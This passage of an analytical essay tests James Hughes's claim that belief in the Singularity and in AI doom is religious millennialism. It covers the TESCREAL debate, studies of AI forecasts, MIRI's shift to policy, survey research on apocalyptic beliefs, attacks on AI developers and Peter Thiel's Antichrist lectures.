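The claim about human action is weaker. People would build the machines, but they would have little control over the timing if Kurzweil is right that nothing interrupts his trends. SIAI did think that human choices would determine the outcome, though mainly the choices of a few programmers. Even if the claim were true of all Singularitarians, it would only distinguish them from premillennialists, because post-millennialists, who are just as religious, also believe that the new world depends on human effort.

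The claim that insiders get no special privilege is hardest to reconcile with Moravec's prediction about latecomers and with the "left behind" theme that Hughes finds among Singularitarians generally. It fits AI doom very well, though. Prophecies usually offer believers something, but a machine that killed everyone would also kill the people who had predicted it.

The list ends with a claim that Singularitarians have evidence for their beliefs, but this is exactly what the two sides disagree about.

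### Apocalypse and extinction

Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, replies as a historian of ideas and adds some parallels that Hughes missed. Late medieval theologians worried that no human idea of goodness could bind an all-powerful God. They distinguished how God had chosen to act from everything God could do. Moynihan compares this with AI researchers' distinction between "aligned" systems, which share human values, and unaligned ones.

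He connects the present dispute with an older one about progress. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was only secularized Christian hope, and therefore illegitimate. Moynihan calls this kind of attack "genealogical undermining". Hans Blumenberg answered in 1964 that the idea of progress had developed because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. People gradually came to see history as something they made themselves, through their own discoveries and inventions. Christianity had also taught them to expect an answer about where history was going, and they stretched the idea of progress to supply one. Blumenberg considered the idea itself sound and attributed only this stretching to religion.

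Moynihan distinguishes human extinction from an apocalypse, in which good and evil finally get what they deserve. After extinction, the universe carries on with nobody left to care about good and evil. He therefore regards extinction as a distinctly modern idea, and Hughes had made much the same point in 2008. Moynihan sees a remnant of religious thinking instead in the hope that a well-designed superintelligence would settle every question and bring history to a perfect close. He admits that he may have given in to a similar temptation at the end of his own book on extinction.

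This reply is the most helpful because critics can learn from it where to direct their suspicion. People who think AI might kill everyone can give up the hope of a perfect future without losing any of their reasons for worry. But Moynihan's history doesn't show that the worry is correct, since a modern idea can be as wrong as an ancient one. He largely takes it for granted that the risks from AI are real.

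### TESCREAL

In recent years the argument about religion has become part of a wider one about Silicon Valley. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligent life to spread through space, the rationalists meant here are an online community devoted to clearer thinking, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Torres noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023) that the label was catching on, and that the investor Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. Torres and Gebru treat the seven as a single bundle with millennial ambitions and connect it with eugenics, racism and right-wing politics.

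Hughes had called Singularitarians millennialists and complained about their billionaire backers years earlier, but he and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, argue against the critics of TESCREAL in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of the criticisms, especially of the rich men involved. But they think the critics imagine a network of companies, universities and charities all working for one toxic creed, and then interpret the evidence to fit. They say each of the philosophies has a progressive wing, which the critics ignore, and that condemning them all makes it harder for the left to think about the future. Both were still discussing what was wrong with the acronym in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

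Hughes had reason to be sensitive about conspiracy theories. Much of his 2012 article is about people who believe them, such as the broadcaster Alex Jones and a retired minister who expected Satan to use transhumanist technology to create demonic hybrids. Hughes also reported that anarchist groups had claimed attacks on scientists and laboratories, and had listed Thiel and the Singularity Institute as targets.

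Torres and Gebru are putting people in an unflattering category, which is much more ordinary than accusing them of a plot. Their defenders answer that, cosmism aside, the overlaps are obvious and most of the labels fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does discuss using genetic selection to raise human intelligence. Hughes's history also supports the defenders, since he describes how the Extropians folded into Humanity+ and the Singularitarians split off from the same movement.

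Real overlaps between people don't show that they share one set of beliefs, let alone that any particular belief is false. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. It can help someone trace who influenced or funded whom, but not determine whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. Gebru and Torres would need a separate argument for that.

Part of Hughes and Sennesh's objection also applies to Hughes's 2012 article. He generalises about Singularitarians from a few famous authors and a novel, and he relies on a fair amount of inference to connect SIAI to Thiel's politics and then to the financial crisis. In his account of the fight over the World Transhumanist Association, he alleges an organised takeover, but he names the organisation, the year and one of the new board members, so others can check the claim.

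Hughes does better on the charge of ignoring progressives. He distinguishes several kinds of transhumanist, gives survey figures for their politics, and devotes much of the article to the left-wing transhumanists he supports. He is less careful with the Singularitarians. He notes that Kurzweil is more liberal than Thiel, but still calls most of them broadly libertarian without giving any figures. If Torres and Gebru should have looked more closely at what effective altruists believe, Hughes should have done the same with the staff of SIAI before accusing them of magical thinking.

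## How have Hughes's testable claims held up?

Several of Hughes's claims about millennialists can now be checked. He was roughly right about the Singularity Institute's politics in 2012, though they later changed. He also predicted attacks on people who build AI, but expected different people to carry them out. His claim about forecasters' dates is weaker than it sounds. The best study of apocalyptic belief supports only part of what he wrote about bias.

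### Dates within a lifetime

Hughes's 2008 chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book repeats Kevin Kelly's remark that most predictions of "electronic transcendence" fall within the predictor's expected lifespan. Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the journalist Joel Garreau. His own version was more specific than Hughes's summary. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* explains that it concerns the latest date a prediction could come true while the forecaster is still alive to enjoy it.

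In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested Kelly's law, which implies that the dates forecasters predict for AI should be close to their own expected deaths. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave some idea of when machines would match human thinking. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would probably die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, so they rejected the law.

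Their test doesn't settle Hughes's looser claim. A 30-year-old who expects AI to arrive when they are 45 counts against Kelly's law but fits Hughes's wording. A participant in an online discussion made the broader count and found that 31 predictions put AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 put it later. Of the 46 forecasters' earliest predictions, 19 fell within the forecaster's lifetime. On these figures, "most" is an exaggeration, though not a huge one.

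Even a clear majority expecting AI within their lifetimes would be poor evidence of wishful thinking, because a young forecaster may have fifty years left and many sober predictions would fall within that time. Comparing forecasters of different ages is more revealing. If they were hoping for a rescue from death, those aged 70 should expect AI much sooner than those aged 30. AI Impacts found almost no such relationship in the institute's data, with a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the number of years until they expected AI.

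Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had arrived at their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The lifespan test is unaffected because it doesn't use that column, but Grace also noticed that Kurzweil, Moravec and several others appear more than once, so the predictions are not fully independent. The dataset also came from the organisation Hughes had criticised, although outsiders could find the mistake only because the data were public.

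A bigger limitation is that the database covers human-level AI in general, whereas Kelly and Hughes were thinking of people who hoped to escape into machines. A test restricted to those people might give a different result.

Armstrong and Sotala did find some support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. After Grace's correction, Armstrong sorted the forecasters again. Among researchers trying to build human-level AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 47% among futurists. The samples are small, but they suggest a more ordinary bias than fear of death. A date twenty years away is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but a wrong prediction won't embarrass the forecaster soon.

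Hughes's two main examples don't fit the law neatly either. Vinge, who was born in 1944, gave a range of 2005 to 2030, when he would have been about 60 to 86. He died in 2024. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so he probably won't live to see the Singularity he predicts for that year unless medicine improves as much as he expects.

Vinge's range looks much less fanciful than it did when Hughes was writing. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure for March 2025 was about an hour, but the two can't be compared directly because the later tasks are new and harder. METR estimated that this task length was doubling about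 every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. People still direct the research, so the Singularity as Vinge described it hasn't happened, but it would be rash to rule it out by 2030.

This progress makes Hughes's test less useful, because when someone expects superhuman AI in five years, the date will fall within their lifetime whatever their motives are. We can't infer from the progress whether wishful thinking influenced the forecasters, since a person can want something to be true and still be right about it.

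### Collective action and government

Hughes wrote that Singularitarians saw no need for collective action to bring about the Singularity and thought governments "too slow and stupid" to prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, in the same 2008 book as Hughes's, suggests this was a fair, if unkind, description of his position. Yudkowsky said that no strategy requiring everybody's cooperation was workable. He thought winning over a majority could sometimes work, but only for people with decades to build a movement. SIAI's plan needed only a small group with enough talent and money.

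The institute, by then called MIRI, later reversed its priorities. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it considered very unlikely to succeed in time. The previous year, Yudkowsky had called in *Time* for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, asked governments to agree to a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

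In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Few of these people are Singularitarians, so the statement is mainly evidence that the worry had spread. MIRI is the better test of Hughes's claim because it is the organisation he was describing.

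I̶t seems, then, that Hughes described SIAI accurately and the movement changed.

Hughes's explanation is harder to defend. He listed apocalyptic pessimism among the habits of mind that make people underrate politics, but MIRI turned to politics because it had become more pessimistic. Once its staff no longer believed that a small team could solve the problem in time, governments were the main hope left. Politicians were also willing to listen after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which they mostly hadn't been in 2012. The earlier neglect of politics may have been a judgement about what was achievable at the time rather than a symptom of millennialism.

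MIRI's new position is also fairly close to what Hughes recommended in 2008. He wanted rules for whole fields of technology instead of a search for individual heroes and villains, and a treaty on superintelligence would set such rules. The treaty would do nothing for his other aim of sharing the benefits of technology equally.

The optimists don't seem to fit his description either. Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cost lives, and he has little patience with regulators. In 2025 his investment firm helped fund a political group that campaigns against strict AI laws. People who were sure that nothing could stop the technology would have no reason to spend money on elections.

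### Responses to risk

Hughes's central claim in 2008 was that millennialism biases how people judge catastrophic risks and what they want to do about them. He offered historical examples but no measurements. Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues (2026) have since supplied some measurements in *End of world beliefs are common*. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 American adults, recruiting Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before the survey.

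The questionnaire had 25 items covering five aspects of belief about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much personal influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. The researchers then randomly assigned each respondent to answer questions about one of five kinds of global risk. In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, Petrova (2026) gives unregulated AI as an example from the technological category, which also included disinformation.

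People who thought the end was near judged the risks more severe and were more willing to support extreme action against them. Those who expected humans to cause the end also judged the risks more severe, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme action. These patterns remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies.

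The effects were moderate. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. Each share corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4. StudyFinds' comparison with political conservatism is misleading because the figure it gives for conservatism, less than 6%, is for variation in who holds end-of-world beliefs.

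The results support Hughes's claim about fatalism. People who leave the end of the world to God are less interested in preventing it, much as he said of premillennialists. The results go against his claim about pessimism, at least if support for extreme action counts as support for collective action.

It is unclear whether this result should count. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime*, quotes the paper's list of extreme actions: spending 10% of America's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. Hughes would presumably have welcomed a large public programme, but the other two are close to the authoritarianism and violence he warned about. A combined score for all three can't distinguish people eager for democratic action from people eager for revolution, so it can't show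 which of Hughes's expectations was right.

Matthew Billet told the German broadcaster DW that some survey respondents took the end of the world to mean human extinction, while others meant a collapse or transformation of civilisation that might even lead to utopia. Respondents who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action, which the researchers found puzzling. This is less surprising if some of those respondents resemble Hughes's millenarians, who want to overthrow the old order because they expect something better afterwards, but the published summaries don't show whether they do.

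The study also does not show that apocalyptic beliefs distort anyone's judgement. The researchers would have needed to know how severe the risks really are, because a respondent who takes nuclear war very seriously may be correct. The survey was observational, so some other trait could cause both the beliefs and the attitudes to risk.

The survey provides even less evidence about AI doom in particular. Only about 280 people would have received the technological category, and AI was one item in it. The respondents were members of the public, chosen for their religious variety, and presumably few were Singularitarians. Still, someone who thinks that AI developers may soon kill everyone believes that the end is near and that humans will cause it. Both beliefs were associated with taking risks more seriously, which is consistent with MIRI's turn to politics.

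### Violence against AI developers

Hughes expected religious and secular apocalyptic groups to attack transhumanists and Singularitarians. He had two precedents. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign against modern technology. In 2011 anarchist groups inspired by Kaczynski attacked scientists and laboratories in several countries. Hughes thought the American far right would carry out similar attacks, since it had guns, close-knit groups and violent visions of the end, and some of its members were already fitting killer robots and genetic engineering into their prophecies.

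Hughes was puzzled that Singularitarians hadn't become violent. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor sets out to kill the scientists whose work will lead to a machine war, and more and more Singularitarians feared a similar war. Yet few did more than give a little money to research on friendly AI. Hughes suggested this was because the men involved hadn't grown up with guns or served in the military, saw the computer as their means of changing the world, and rarely lived near anyone who agreed with them.

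There have since been threats and at least one serious attack. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices because of a reported threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged a man with attacking the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with an incendiary device. They alleged, as evidence of his motive, that he had been carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI.

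Hughes was right that people building AI would become targets, but he was less accurate about who would attack them. If the prosecutors are right, a secular fear of AI was enough to motivate the man charged in April, without any belief in Satan or a biblical timetable. Hughes had been surprised by how peaceful people with this secular fear were. A single case is weak evidence of how dangerous the belief is, especially now that so many people hold some version of it.

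The case raises a doubt about his explanation for the earlier peace. If Singularitarians were peaceful only because of their backgrounds and isolation, violence should become more likely as the fear spreads to other kinds of people. That may be happening. But Hughes overlooked a simpler reason for restraint. Killing a researcher wouldn't stop AI, because others would carry on, and it would turn the public against the cause. Someone who wants an international treaty therefore has a practical reason to oppose such attacks as well as a moral one.

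His 2008 warning was more general and has held up better. He wrote that violence becomes likely whenever people give particular scientists, politicians or companies a special role in their story of how the world ends. This applies to secular stories as much as religious ones, whether or not the danger is real.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Hughes also expected religious prophecies and stories about AI to merge, citing Christians who regarded transhumanists as servants of Satan. In September and October 2025, Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who rules the world before Christ's return in many Christian accounts of the end times. *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* reported on recordings of the lectures.

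Thiel argued that a modern Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about disaster and offering a world government as protection. He said this figure would want to stop science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. Thiel had once been the main backer of Yudkowsky's institute.

The stories did merge, but Thiel reversed the roles Hughes had expected. In the prophecies Hughes collected, the people building the new technology were on the Devil's side, whereas Thiel says the danger comes from people who want to stop them. Hughes partly anticipated this, since he named Thiel among the right-wing technologists who might complicate his forecast by making parts of the transhumanist vision acceptable to religious conservatives.

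The lectures are weak evidence of a wider trend, because Thiel was one wealthy man speaking to a selected audience. Many religious conservatives have taken the opposite position, and Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence within weeks of the last lecture. But Thiel did assign living people roles in the end of the world, a habit Hughes warned about in 2008.
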